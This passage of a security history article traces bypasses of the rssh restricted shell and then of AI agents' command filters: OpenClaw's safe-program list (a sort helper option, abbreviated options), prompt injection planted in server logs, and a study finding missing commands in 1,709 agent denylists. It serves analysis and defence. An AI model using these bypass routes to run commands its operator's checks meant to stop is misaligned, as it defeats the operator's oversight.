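The second step didn't account for how each program reads its options. If a harmless option had an attached value containing a forbidden letter, rssh refused the request. Martin knew this, and a comment in the code calls the search "a little over-zealous" and says that getting it completely right was not worth the effort. The manual page advises users with this problem to write each option separately, and says a complete parser for the permitted programs is outside the project's scope.

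For `cvs`, Martin did not expect any filter to work. A user who is allowed to update the stored files can also upload a program, and `cvs` has several ways to run it. The manual page recommends a chroot jail. Such a user would still get a shell there but could reach only the files in the jail.

### The three flaws of 2012

The first flaw, CVE-2012-3478, came from the order of the steps. Henrik Erkkonen found that a user could bypass rssh by manipulating environment variables in the request. This worked even if the server did not accept variables from the user's computer, according to the advisory quoted in *CVE Request* (2012) by Russ Allbery, who maintained the rssh package in Debian.

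The advisory gives no further details, but the fix in Debian's *Bug#684554* (2012) makes the cause fairly clear. rssh had checked the line before expanding it. The search missed words that began with a dollar sign because they had no leading hyphen, but expansion could turn them into forbidden options. The new version expands the line first, then checks the arguments that the program will receive.

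The second flaw, CVE-2012-2251, arose after `rsync` 3 gave `-e` a second meaning (Hoger, 2012, *CVE-2012-2251 rssh*). When `rsync` runs with `--server`, as the server's end of a copy, `-e` introduces the protocol version and a list of supported features. Every normal request from a newer `rsync` therefore contained the forbidden letter, and rssh refused it.

Debian and Fedora each shipped a patch that allowed `-e` if `--server` was also present and the value of `-e` did not look suspicious. James Clawson found a way around it, because the patch accepted `--server` anywhere among the arguments, while `rsync` doesn't treat every occurrence as an option. A bare `--` marks the end of the options, and everything after it is a file name. Some options also take the next word as their value, even if it looks like another option. If a user put `--server` in one of these positions, the filter treated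 the command as a server invocation, but `rsync` used the old meaning of `-e` and started a program. An AI agent's list of safe programs later failed in a similar way, because the filter and the program it guarded interpreted the same input differently.

Launchpad's *Change logs for rssh source package in Sid* (2019), a copy of Debian's record, dates the repair to 22 November 2012. The filter stopped accepting `--server` where `rsync` would not treat it as an option. It also began requiring the value of `-e` to have the correct form, instead of searching for incorrect forms.

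The third flaw, CVE-2012-2252, was simpler. The filter searched for `--rsh=`, but `rsync` also accepts the program's name as a separate word after `--rsh`. The same Debian release blocked both forms.

Martin released version 2.3.4 on 27 November to fix the first and third flaws (*Re: rssh security announcement*, 2012). The second existed only in the distributions' patch, which Martin had never adopted. Martin thought the third might hardly matter in the original program, because that program didn't work with recent versions of `rsync`. Administrators with a newer `rsync` therefore had to choose between the original rssh, which blocked it, and the patched version, which had contained an extra flaw.

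### An ordinary copy that loaded a library

CVE-2019-1000018 concerned `scp`, for which rssh still blocked only one option. The security team of ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, found the flaw while taking part in a hacking contest. The attack worked like this:

1. The user uploaded a shared library containing their own code, which the account permitted.
2. The user then asked the server's `scp` to copy a file to another machine. The server itself could be the destination.
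3. `scp` started `ssh` to make the connection.
4. `ssh` has a setting that names a library for communicating with smart cards. The user had set it to the uploaded library, so `ssh` loaded the library and ran the code.

The user could supply this setting through an option, or use an option to name a configuration file that contained it. They could also upload it as the account's default `ssh` configuration. An ordinary `scp` copy with no options would then use the setting, so a longer list of forbidden options would not have caught the command.

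rssh had assumed that the server's `scp` would only send or receive files for the connected user. It could also act as a client and start connections of its own. The repair by Allbery (2019), in *Verify scp command options*, therefore replaced the denylist with an allowlist. It accepts six options and requires one of two, `-f` or `-t`, which make `scp` act as the server's end of a copy and stop it from connecting elsewhere.

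Martin doubted that this was enough. In a 12 February message to the rssh-discuss mailing list on SourceForge, he argued that the default configuration file would remain a danger as long as the user could change it, and that protecting it was the administrator's job. Allbery replied that only `ssh` seemed to read the setting, so keeping `scp` from starting `ssh` should be enough, but conceded that it might not be worth promising any security where users can add files to their home directories.

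The investigation also showed that rssh had not checked arguments at all for accounts in a chroot jail, as Allbery (2019) reported in *Re: rssh Vulnerability*. Allbery had not noticed because their own accounts did not use a jail. A jail still limited what an attacker could reach, but administrators who had followed Martin's advice to set one up had lost the argument filter.

### A configuration file that redefined the options

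In *rssh vulnerabilities in rsync support*, published a few days later, Allbery (2019) announced fixes for two more flaws, both found by Nick Cleaton. CVE-2019-3463 arose because the filter blocked options that named a program but did not look for `--daemon`, which makes `rsync` run as a service, or `--config`, which names the service's configuration file. That file can specify a command to run before each transfer, so a user could run a command by uploading a configuration file and pointing `rsync` to it.

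CVE-2019-3464 is harder to foresee. Debian's `rsync` uses a library called popt to interpret its command line, and popt first looks for a file called `.popt` in the user's home directory. This file can redefine existing options. A user could upload one that made `--server`, which the filter required, behave like `--rsh`, which it blocked. The filter received the same arguments as `rsync` and interpreted them correctly according to the `rsync` manual, but it did not account for `.popt`.

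Allbery had not known that popt existed. The fix removes the variable HOME before starting `rsync`, because popt uses HOME to find the file. Allbery called this fragile, since a later version of popt could look up the home directory in the system's list of accounts instead. Making the home directory unwritable for the user is safer, but while an administrator can do this, rssh cannot easily do it.

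Both of the year's attacks through default configuration files depended on a writable home directory, which was an old problem. Before version 3.5, OpenSSH read environment variables from a file in that directory, and a user could set them to make rssh load their own code. The manual page already described the remedy for that case, which was to let users upload only to a separate directory. This precaution is easy to overlook on a file-transfer account, whose purpose is to let people write files.

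Cleaton also found that the filter stopped checking arguments at `--`. If `--` was the value of another option, `rsync` kept reading and treated the later arguments as options. The filter now checks every argument, including file names, so a user with a file called `--rsh` must write `./--rsh`. The filter's final form, which Allbery (2013) began in *Verify rsync command options* and later revised, accepts `--server` only as the first argument, where `rsync` itself always puts it.

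### What the tighter filter broke

Debian released the `scp` allowlist on 28 January 2019. Allbery expected it to disable a mode for copying between two remote machines, and the release notes describe this as an acceptable loss. But the filter also accepted only one file name, so users could no longer fetch several files from a server at once. Allbery relaxed the rule on 10 February, and Bonaccorso (2019), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 4377-2] rssh regression update*, announced the correction for Debian's stable version the next day.

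Programs that used libssh2, a library for making SSH connections, still could not connect. The library sends two of the permitted options joined together, as `-pf` or `-pt`, and the filter recognised them only as separate words. Allbery added the joined forms on 18 February, and users of Debian stable got them four days later, as Muehlenhoff (2019), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 4377-3] rssh security update*, reported. A filter that permits six options had needed three releases in three weeks. The 2006 filter would have accepted both kinds of request, because it searched only for forbidden letters.

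One change, a ban on `rsync`'s `--daemon` option, was never corrected. In November 2019, Alain Williams reported to the mailing list that an update had broken a backup system in use since 2012. The system used `--daemon` in a mode where `rsync` runs through an existing SSH connection and gives the user access only to directories listed in a configuration file. Allbery had learned of this mode from Cleaton in February but could not be sure that it was safe under rssh. Its safety depends on whether the user can change the configuration file, which the filter cannot determine from the command line. Allbery told Williams that sites could remove the ban themselves if they had checked this and the other options.

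### Two views of rssh in January 2019

Allbery first responded to the ESnet report in a message on 18 January, saying that a denylist is not sufficient for programs with so many features. Allbery suggested that remaining users should probably abandon rssh, and attached an untested patch for those who had not yet moved.

In *Re: rssh Vulnerability*, Martin (2019) agreed on 23 January, writing that people with "serious security applications" should consider rssh "insecurable" and unmaintained. Martin regretted giving in to requests for `cvs` and `rsync`, and did not believe the general problem had a workable solution. New features in the operating system, OpenSSH and the permitted programs kept creating ways around the filter. According to Martin, a robust solution would need OpenSSH's developers to build support into their tools.

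Allbery's reply of 29 January was more appreciative. Allbery had used rssh for years as "defense in depth", to limit the damage if something went wrong. The main use was internal backups with `rsync`, where the connecting machine was already partly trusted. But on the same day, Allbery told the list that they expected to ask Debian to remove rssh before its next stable release.

The two differ mostly in the use they had in mind. A misconfigured, partly trusted backup server will probably not send a library disguised as a smart-card driver, but an attacker who has taken over that server might. An administrator who relies on rssh therefore needs the other layers of security to work even if rssh fails.

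Gentoo, another Linux distribution, dropped the package in June 2020. In January 2021, Spenser Truex sent the mailing list a patch to update rssh's security notes and learned from the replies that the program was no longer maintained. Truex had installed it from the project's website, which Martin had forgotten to update.

### Narrower ways to permit copying

Allbery and Martin discussed several alternatives to a general filter, including rrsync, a script that comes with `rsync` and restricts an account to the server's end of an `rsync` copy, within one directory. It parses the whole command line. Allbery thought it also derived its list of permitted options from `rsync`'s source code, which would help keep the list current when an option such as `-e` acquires a new meaning. rrsync has to parse commands for only one program, whereas Debian's version of rssh handled six. Even so, Allbery said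 only that rrsync might be safe.

rush takes the opposite approach. It is a restricted shell for many programs, with a configuration language in which the administrator writes rules about what to allow and refuse. Allbery had read some of the documentation without examining the program, and doubted that anyone could write good enough rules. An administrator would have to know how each program interprets its arguments, what its options can lead to and which files its libraries read. rssh's maintainers had missed details of all three kinds.

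In a third design, the server ignores the client's command and always runs the same one. Allbery considered writing a small program that would always start `rsync` as a server with a standard set of options. OpenSSH already has a similar feature. An administrator can attach a forced command to a user's SSH key, and the server runs it regardless of what the client requests. Allbery recommended a forced command to Williams, whose backup probably used the same arguments every time.

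With a fixed command, the client supplies no arguments, so there is nothing to filter. Debian's rssh came close to this for `svnserve`, which it allowed with exactly one argument, `-t`. However, a fixed command cannot name a different file each night. A forced command can read the client's original request from an environment variable, as rrsync does, but then it has to check the arguments in that request.

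Even when the arguments are fixed, files that the user controls can change what the program does with them. Allbery pointed out in February that the `.popt` attack would work against their own proposal if the user could write to the home directory. Cleaton suggested forcing `rsync` to start in daemon mode, which its developers designed for untrusted users, with a configuration file that only the administrator can change. That file determines which directories the user can read and write. Users would have to change their copying commands to refer to directories by the names in the file instead of by path.

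Cleaton had also written libcallfilt, a second line of defence that works like sudo's original NOEXEC. Martin objected that a program can bypass such a library by making system calls directly. Cleaton answered that an attacker who can make a program do that is already running their own code, and that libcallfilt is meant for the earlier stage, when the attacker can control only the program's options. If an administrator had used it to stop the server's `scp` from starting other programs, the ESnet attack would have failed at the third step.

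Allbery considered OpenSSH's support for `sftp` closer to the correct solution. The client asks for the file-transfer service by name, without sending a command line for a shell to interpret, and then uses that service to open, read or write files. The administrator can also have OpenSSH put the session in a chroot jail, so the limit on files doesn't depend on how arguments are parsed. Martin believed that OpenSSH had offered this since about version 4.9, though only for `sftp`, and gave it as one reason for working less on rssh.

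This arrangement now also works for many people who use `scp`. LWN, a news site about Linux, reported that OpenSSH's developers had come to consider the old `scp` protocol deprecated. Since version 9.0, released in April 2022, OpenSSH's `scp` command has used the `sftp` protocol by default. Okafor could therefore keep using `scp` while the administrator limited his account to `sftp` and one upload directory. Users who need `rsync` would still need one of the other designs.

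In October 2022, Logan, a subscriber to rssh's mailing list, described an even narrower replacement. Logan had written an `sftp` server in Python that presents only a virtual file system and has no shell. It cannot create symbolic links or change file attributes because Logan did not write those functions. It runs at roughly a tenth of OpenSSH's speed, which was fast enough for uploading Logan's finished software builds.

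## An AI agent's list of safe programs

Allbery made the last fixes to rssh's filter in 2019. Seven years later, the developers of an AI agent ran into several of the same problems while trying to let it sort and count lines of text without supervision.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers as a personal assistant. Its owner, called the operator, sends it requests through a chat service such as Slack or Telegram. According to its security guidance, OpenClaw is meant for one trusted operator and is not a security barrier between hostile users who share an agent.

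### When OpenClaw asks for approval

OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox or directly on a real machine. For commands on a real machine, its *Exec approvals* describes three security levels. "Deny" blocks every command, "full" allows every command, and "allowlist" allows only those that match a list. A separate setting controls when OpenClaw asks the operator for approval. In "on-miss" mode, it asks only when a command does not match the list, and if it cannot reach anyone, it refuses the command by default.

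An ordinary entry on the list names a program and permits any arguments unless the operator adds a pattern for them. A sudo rule without arguments works the same way. This is awkward for the small text tools that an agent needs constantly. Suppose an operator, Priya, asks her agent which errors occur most often in a web server's log. The agent might join five or six programs in a pipeline, where each passes its output to the next, and every one has to satisfy the list. Approving each new pipeline by hand would be tedious. If Priya added all the programs to the list instead, the agent could use `head`, which shows the beginning of a file, on any file she can read.

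### What the setting assumes about a program

OpenClaw has a third choice for such tools, a setting called "safe bins". In allowlist mode, programs named there can run without their own allowlist entries. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* explains the underlying assumption that a safe program works only on the stream of text it receives from another program. The default list has six programs: `cut` extracts columns, `uniq` merges repeated lines, `head` and `tail` show the beginning and end of a text, `tr` replaces characters, and `wc` counts lines, words and bytes.

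Most of these programs will also open a file if given its name. To prevent this, OpenClaw checks their arguments and refuses file names, anything that looks like a path, and options that open files. It also passes the arguments as literal text, so the shell does not expand wildcards or variables in them. "Safe" therefore applies to a program only when it is called in this restricted way. The documentation calls the setting "a narrow fast-path for stream filters, not a general trust list".

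OpenClaw's developers have given up on checking arguments for some programs. `awk`, `sed` and `jq` process text according to small programs that the user writes, and OpenClaw never treats them as safe, even if the operator lists them. `jq` can also load code from a startup file, much as `rsync` could pick up new option definitions from `.popt`.

Several of these rules were introduced to fix security flaws. Before version 2026.2.14 (OpenClaw numbers its releases by date), the check examined the arguments before the shell expanded them, the same flaw found in rssh in 2012. According to an advisory reproduced by the security company Miggo, safe programs could therefore read files without approval. The release notes *openclaw 2026.2.19* describe a subtler leak. Whether a command was allowed could depend on whether a file existed, so anyone who could make the agent try commands could find out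 which files were on the machine. The check now looks only at the arguments.

### One option and its shortened names

`uniq` merges repeated lines only if they are next to each other, so people usually run `sort` first. OpenClaw's default list included `sort` until version 2026.2.19, which removed it and the search tool `grep`. The release removed `sort` because it has an option that saves its output to a file. OSV's *GHSA-4685-c5cp-vp95* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, explains that this option could let a supposed filter write files. The same release fixed a related flaw, described in OSV's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* (2026), in which the check missed the option if the agent wrote it in a different form.

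An operator who missed `sort` could add it back by hand. But GNU's version of the program has another option, which names a helper program. When `sort` has too much data to hold in memory, it stores some of it in temporary files, and the option lets the user choose a program to compress them. OpenClaw's rules for `sort` permitted this option. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25426 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, shows how the operator could lose control:

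1. The agent asks to run `sort` and uses the option to name some other program.
2. OpenClaw finds `sort` on the safe list and the option among those it permits, so it treats the command as allowed.
3. Because OpenClaw is in on-miss mode, it does not ask the operator.
4. `sort` starts the other program, which runs with OpenClaw's own rights.

OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.2.22 on 23 February, which changed the check to refuse the option. The release also required every safe program to have its own profile, which sets out what arguments it may receive. Previously, OpenClaw applied generic rules to any listed program without specific ones, so an operator could list a language interpreter and OpenClaw might treat it as a harmless filter.

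The refusal of the helper option soon proved inadequate. Many GNU programs let users shorten a long option name if only one option begins that way. OpenClaw compared each argument with the full name, so it did not recognise shortened forms that `sort` accepted. NVD's *CVE-2026-28363* (2026) classifies the flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

According to OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026), OpenClaw's check accepted unknown long options if they came with a value attached. A shortened option name could therefore pass, because it did not match the forbidden name and was not rejected as unknown. Refusing all unknown options would have blocked it, even with an incomplete denylist.

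Version 2026.2.23 fixed this. OpenClaw now accepts only long options it recognises, and it refuses abbreviations that could stand for more than one option. Allbery had made the same change from a denylist to an allowlist for `scp`. OpenClaw can be stricter than rssh, however, because a mistake may only mean that the operator has to answer a prompt. It sends a command with an unfamiliar one-letter option through the ordinary approval process, whereas a legitimate request that rssh refused failed outright.

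The release notes *openclaw 2026.2.23* do not mention the fix. An operator who relied on them to decide whether to update would have had to learn about the flaw from the NVD entry, published on 26 February, or from the project's advisory in March. Miggo lists another flaw, in how OpenClaw identified the program file, as fixed in version 2026.2.24. OpenClaw trusted some directories used by package managers, where an attacker with write permission could put a different program under a listed name.

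Other agents have similar problems. *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a survey by Adversa AI found a fault in the command filtering of ten out of eleven open-source agents. OpenClaw was not among them.

### Who was exposed

Both flaws in the handling of the helper option required OpenClaw to be in allowlist mode, to ask only about commands that did not match, and to have `sort` on the safe list. According to Positive Technologies' copy of the advisory, default installations were not affected because `sort` is not on the default list. This is true from version 2026.2.19 onwards, but the advisory's affected range also includes earlier versions, which had `sort` on the list by default. Some operators who had not updated may therefore have been exposed without adding it themselves.

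Operators had to choose allowlist mode. In February, according to Miggo, OpenClaw ran commands in a sandbox by default. By May, OpenClaw's documentation described a default called "YOLO" for commands on real machines, which lets them run without approval. Operators who kept that default had no check for an attacker to bypass. The flaws mattered to more careful operators, who had set up approvals and expected a prompt before anything unusual ran.

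An operator who had put `sort` on the ordinary allowlist, with no pattern for its arguments, would have given the agent the same power even if the software had no flaw. The helper option counted as a vulnerability under the safe-program setting because that setting was supposed to exclude it.

### Scores from 5.8 to 9.9

The published severity scores for these two closely related flaws, which depend on assumptions about the attack, vary widely. For the helper option, OSV's *CVE-2026-32010* (2026) gives 5.8, OSV's *GHSA-vmqr-rc7x-3446* (2026), a second record of the same fix, gives 6.4, and Positive Technologies gives 8.8. For the shortened names, the project's advisory gives 8.8 and OSV's *GHSA-7977-c43c-xpwj* (2026) gives 9.9.

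| Score | Flaw | Where the attacker acts | Difficulty | Rights needed beforehand | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | Helper option | On the machine | High | Ordinary | Alters data and disrupts service, but exposes no secrets |
| 6.4 | Helper option | On the machine | High | Extensive | Also exposes secrets |
| 8.8 | Both | Over a network | Low | Ordinary | Also exposes secrets |
| 9.9 | Shortened names | Over a network | Low | Ordinary | Also reaches beyond OpenClaw itself |

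The 5.8 is a CVSS version 4 score, while the other scores in the table use version 3. The difference in versions explains little of the gap, because the shortened names score 8.7 on version 4 in the project's advisory.

The scores differ mainly in where they place the attacker and how hard they rate the attack. Either location is defensible, because the command runs on the operator's machine but the text that prompted it may have come from anywhere. The two lowest scores are based on a high difficulty rating, presumably because of the unusual settings, while the higher scores seem to be based on those settings already being in place. The higher scores are therefore more informative for an operator who has those settings, but none of the scores applies to an operator who has never had `sort` on the safe list.

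The 5.8 score also rests on the assumption that the attacker learns no secrets. That doesn't fit a flaw that lets an attacker start a program of their choice, because the program could read whatever OpenClaw can read. The 9.9 and the 8.8 for the shortened names differ only in whether the damage extends beyond OpenClaw.

All of these scores are based on an attacker who already has some rights on the system. That describes a person who is allowed to send the agent messages, but not a stranger whose text the agent happens to read.

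### Commands that begin as somebody else's text

Marek chose to open a shell from his editor, and Tymshare's customer chose to type the name of the billing file. An AI agent's commands, however, come from a language model, which bases them on all the text it is given. Besides the operator's request, this can include web pages, emails, documents and the output of earlier commands. If text from these other sources is worded as an instruction, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection.

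Priya's question about her server's log is enough to allow it. Web servers commonly record the address each visitor requests, and that address can contain a sentence. A stranger could therefore put an instruction in the log without an account on her machine or any way to message her agent. When the agent reads the log, the model's input includes the stranger's instruction along with Priya's request. OpenClaw warns that the content an agent reads is a danger even if only the operator can message the agent, and that smaller and older models are easier to steer.

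The agent is then much like Hardy's compiler, since it uses Priya's rights to carry out a stranger's request. But the compiler received the customer's file name as a separate argument, so a better system could have attached the customer's authority to that name. A language model may draw on several texts when it writes a command, and the finished command does not show which of them it came from.

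This changes what an operator has to judge before trusting a list. An administrator who gives Ines a narrow sudo rule can consider whether she is likely to abuse it and later ask her about an odd log entry. But Priya can't use her own honesty to predict which commands her agent will run, because they also depend on people she has never met.

The other difference is that an agent can write commands faster than a person can read them, and each request for approval holds up its work. In OpenClaw, an unanswered request expires after 30 minutes by default, and the command does not run. An operator who is away from the keyboard has good reason to let more commands run without a prompt, and the safe-program setting exists for that purpose.

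OpenClaw's developers have since added an automatic reviewer to reduce the number of prompts. According to OpenClaw, the reviewer can approve only one low-risk command at a time. It is instructed to treat the command's text as untrusted, and if the text contains an attempt to influence its decision, OpenClaw refers the command to a person. However, the reviewer receives only commands that don't match the list. OpenClaw runs matching commands directly, so a command that the safe-program check wrongly accepts reaches neither the reviewer nor the operator.

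## A test of 1,709 command denylists written for AI agents

OpenClaw's developers started with a list of permitted programs, but the list of forbidden options within it caused problems. Many developers who use coding agents rely on a denylist alone, which lists the commands the agent must never run. In June 2026, Chuyang Chen and Zhiqiang Lin of Ohio State University published a large test of such lists in *One Goal, Many Commands*. They found that most of the lists blocked some commands for reading, changing or deleting files but omitted others with the same effect.

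### Deny, allow or ask

According to Chen and Lin, agents that work in a terminal commonly sort commands with three lists. The program around the language model first checks a proposed command against a denylist and refuses it if it matches. It then checks an allowlist and runs the command without asking if it matches. All other commands belong to the ask-list, which is usually not written out. These go to an evaluator, normally the user but in some agents a second language model.

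Coding agents apply these rules differently. Anthropic says its agent, Claude Code, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, which force a prompt, and then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. In OpenAI's agent, Codex, the strictest matching rule wins, and the rules apply to commands that run outside its sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. OpenCode, an open-source agent, uses the last rule that matches. It allows shell commands by default, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*, so if a user only adds a few deny rules, any shell command they don't match runs without a prompt.

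Chen and Lin call the denylist the "load-bearing" part of the scheme. They argue that users approve 93% of the requests they see because they are tired of answering them, so the ask-list works almost like a second allowlist.

The 93% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduces a mode where a model reviews commands in the user's place. The post doesn't give the number of users, the period or the method. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the approval rate at 97%, also without describing the sample. Neither figure shows that users have stopped reading the requests. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads them all carefully will still approve 97, and Anthropic thinks most requests are probably safe and routine.

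An experiment in the August post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt, and 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

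Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers who were. But the testers had equally little at stake throughout a session, so the decline still suggests fatigue. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

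Attention alone would not make the ask-list reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of misuse and attributed 105 of them partly to problems with user review. The agent had run with automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt had not told the user enough in 31. A request to run a project's setup script, for example, shows the script's name but not what the script will do. Chen and Lin's premise that much depends on the denylist is therefore reasonable, although the 93% figure does not establish it.

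### What it means to block an operation

One of the lists came from an open-source project that uses Claude Code. It blocks six programs, `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` and `grep`, if their arguments contain `.env`. Developers commonly keep passwords and access keys in files with that ending. All six programs print text from a file, so the project's developers presumably wanted to stop the agent from reading those secrets. But the list omits programs that copy, compare or encode files, which can also print a file's text.

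Chen and Lin separate a command from its effect. An operation is a change in the state of some part of the system, such as its files, written as a function *o* : *S* → *S*, where *S* is the set of possible states. A command *c* with arguments *a* performs *o* if running it in state *s* leaves the system in state *o*(*s*). Terminal output counts as part of the state, so reading a file is also an operation. Two programs that work differently perform the same operation if they produce the same result.

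A rule in a denylist, by contrast, looks only at the text of a command. A list *L* refuses a command if at least one of its rules matches. There are then two conditions to consider:

- *L* blocks *o* if it refuses at least one command that performs *o*: ∃ *c*, *a* : performs(*c*, *a*, *o*) ∧ refuses(*L*, *c*, *a*).
- *L* fully blocks *o* if, in addition, it refuses every command that performs *o*: ∀ *c*, *a* : performs(*c*, *a*, *o*) ⇒ refuses(*L*, *c*, *a*).

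Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". If a list meets the first condition but not the second, it blocks the operation incompletely, and each command it misses is a bypass. The first condition excludes operations that the list's author did not want to prevent. For example, the project's list blocks reading `.env` files incompletely, but it does not block reading the project's introductory README file at all, so the latter is not a gap under the definition.

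These formulas cover only the commands installed on a particular machine, so a denylist that is complete on one computer can be incomplete on another, and can become incomplete when somebody installs a new program.

The second formula above omits a "not" sign that the paper prints before the last part. With that sign, the formula requires the list to refuse none of the commands that perform the operation. This contradicts the first condition, so no list could fully block an operation. The sign appears to be an error only in the printed definition, because the paper's explanation of the formula gives the meaning above and its results include lists that fully block an operation.

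### Trying every program on a machine

Chen and Lin took their lists from settings files in public projects on GitHub. They found 24,453 projects with a denylist for Claude Code and chose 1,000 at random to save time. They added 136 lists for Codex and 573 for OpenCode. The 1,709 lists contain 13,332 rules, about eight each. Most of the projects are little known, and 1,629 had fewer than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Chen and Lin left out OpenClaw because it was changing too quickly, with about one release a day.

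Chen and Lin's tool, ShellSieve, looks for bypasses as follows:

1. It goes through the programs on a Debian 13.5 system. For each one, it gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the program's help text, its manual page and its GTFOBins entry if there is one. The model proposes arguments with which the program, on its own, would perform one of seven file operations.
2. ShellSieve runs the proposed command in a sandbox, on files it has just created, and checks the result.
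3. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and can correct its proposal, up to five times.
4. ShellSieve also runs commands that each denylist refuses, to find out which operations the list blocks. If a program outside the list can perform one of those operations, it is a bypass.

ShellSieve tests whether a command reads a file by putting a unique string in the file and looking for it in the command's output. To test whether a command changes permission bits, it tries to set bits the file does not already have, so a command that does nothing cannot pass. It ignores warnings and error codes because a program may report an error and still print the file.

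Language models sometimes invent options that a program doesn't have, but an invented option will not make the string appear, so the evidence for the bypasses doesn't depend on the model's claims. The run took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, which an attacker could easily afford, as could a developer who wanted to check a list before relying on it.

### How much the lists missed

For each of the seven operations Chen and Lin considered, most of the lists that refuse at least one command for that operation still block it incompletely. The share ranges from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation.

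Two papers have already described this range imprecisely. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, applies it to "shipped" denylists, although the lists came from individual projects, not the agents' makers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the range to different classes of bypass, but it reflects the different operations that the lists were meant to prevent.

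Popular projects did not have reliably more complete lists. For four of the seven operations, projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest share of incomplete lists. But only eleven projects had that many stars, so a single list could change their share by nine percentage points or more. The share of incomplete lists stayed above 44.4% at every level of popularity and above 46.2% for every agent.

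To measure how hard a repair would be, Chen and Lin counted the bypasses that the author of an incomplete list would have to add:

| Operation | Average number of commands to add | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change permission bits | 3 | 1–13 |
| Change owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |

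The number of commands a complete denylist needs varies greatly by operation. Few programs change permission bits, so a careful author could probably finish that list in an afternoon. For reading, even the best of the incomplete lists was missing 200 commands, so adding a seventh or eighth program to the list for `.env` files barely improves it.

### Three explanations for the gaps

Chen and Lin tested three reasons why denylist authors might leave commands out. They conclude that two are real causes and the third is a minor one at best, but the evidence for each of these conclusions is weaker than they suggest.

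One explanation is that denylist authors omit commands they have never heard of. Chen and Lin ranked commands by popularity among Debian users and found that less popular ones were more likely to be bypasses. The paper contradicts itself about whether this pattern holds for deletion. It first describes deletion as an exception, where popularity made practically no difference, but a few lines later reports the pattern for all seven operations.

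Even where the pattern is clear, it may have another cause. An author who knows many obscure commands may still list only the common ones, because those are the ones an agent will normally try.

Another explanation is that an author may deliberately leave a versatile program off the list because it has harmless uses, even though it can also perform a forbidden operation. Chen and Lin compared 35 commands that perform several of the seven operations with 109 that perform only one. The versatile commands bypassed a median of 664 lists, and the others a median of 281. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006) but small on the paper's scale.

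This comparison is biased toward commands that perform several operations, because Chen and Lin added up each command's bypasses over all seven. A command that performs three of them has three chances to get past a list, so it would score higher even if list authors chose their entries at random. The test also cannot show that list authors left anything out deliberately, since nobody asked them.

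Chen and Lin reject the explanation that people who write denylists overlook commands whose abilities are hidden behind some other purpose. They tested this using tldr-pages, a collection of short, volunteer-written summaries of each command's most common uses. If hidden abilities were the main problem, they argue, bypasses should be more frequent among commands whose summaries do not mention the operation. They found the opposite. Among commands whose summaries mention reading files, 45.0% were bypasses for reading, compared with 15.3% of the rest. Over all operations, the figures were 40.1% and 5.7%.

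But most commands whose summaries do not mention reading probably cannot print a file at all, and so cannot be bypasses. This lowers the second percentage regardless of what the list writers knew. The percentages also don't show which group contains more bypasses. If a machine had 100 commands whose summaries mention reading and 900 whose summaries do not, the reported rates would give 45 bypasses in the first group and about 138 in the second. Chen and Lin conclude that the overlooked commands are mostly ones with the ability "documented in plain sight", but that conclusion would require knowing the sizes of the two groups.

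A better test of all three explanations would take only the commands that can perform an operation and compare those that authors listed with those they left out.

### What the authors of the lists wanted

Chen and Lin inferred each author's aim from the rules because they did not interview any authors. If a list blocks one command that performs an operation, they assume its author wanted to prevent that operation. This assumption is almost certainly right for the six programs and the `.env` files.

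The method would count some other lists as incomplete although they may do what their authors wanted. Running a program is not one of the seven operations, because it has no single effect on the file system that ShellSieve could check. The study therefore treats a list that forbids language interpreters as an attempt to prevent the things an interpreter can do, such as creating and deleting files. An author may have forbidden an interpreter for a different reason, for instance because the project has its own tool for running scripts. Similarly, somebody who forbids the usual command for deleting whole directories may be worried about one common accident and not mind the deletion of single files.

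Chen and Lin claim that their results are a lower bound. This is true of the number of commands that can perform an operation, but their figure for the share of lists that fail may be too high, because a wrong guess about what a list's author was trying to do can raise it.

A denylist is also a poor way to express what developers want. Yan studied security rules that developers had written in plain language in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code gives to its model. Only about 4% to 16% of these rules had a matching control in Claude Code, depending on how exact the match had to be. There is a control for a rule against running `npm publish`, which releases a software package, but not for a rule against committing secrets, which means saving them in the project's history, because the controls can recognise commands and paths but cannot inspect the text that the agent is about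 to save. The developer can only forbid some commands that might lead to a secret being committed.

### Other limits of the test

The study leaves out network operations because testing them would have required simulated servers. This is a large gap for anyone worried about leaked secrets. A denylist might block an agent from sending passwords to a stranger but not from reading them, or the reverse, and of the two, the study tested only reading.

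All the tests ran on one Debian system with the usual GNU programs, so the figure of 217 describes only that system, although the general problem does not depend on it. A developer's laptop may have more programs, and therefore more bypasses, while a small container may have fewer.

The study also assumes that the agent applies every rule perfectly, but a rule can miss a program that it names. Anthropic warns that a deny rule does not match a program when the agent starts it in a different form, and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such misses are in addition to the gaps that ShellSieve found.

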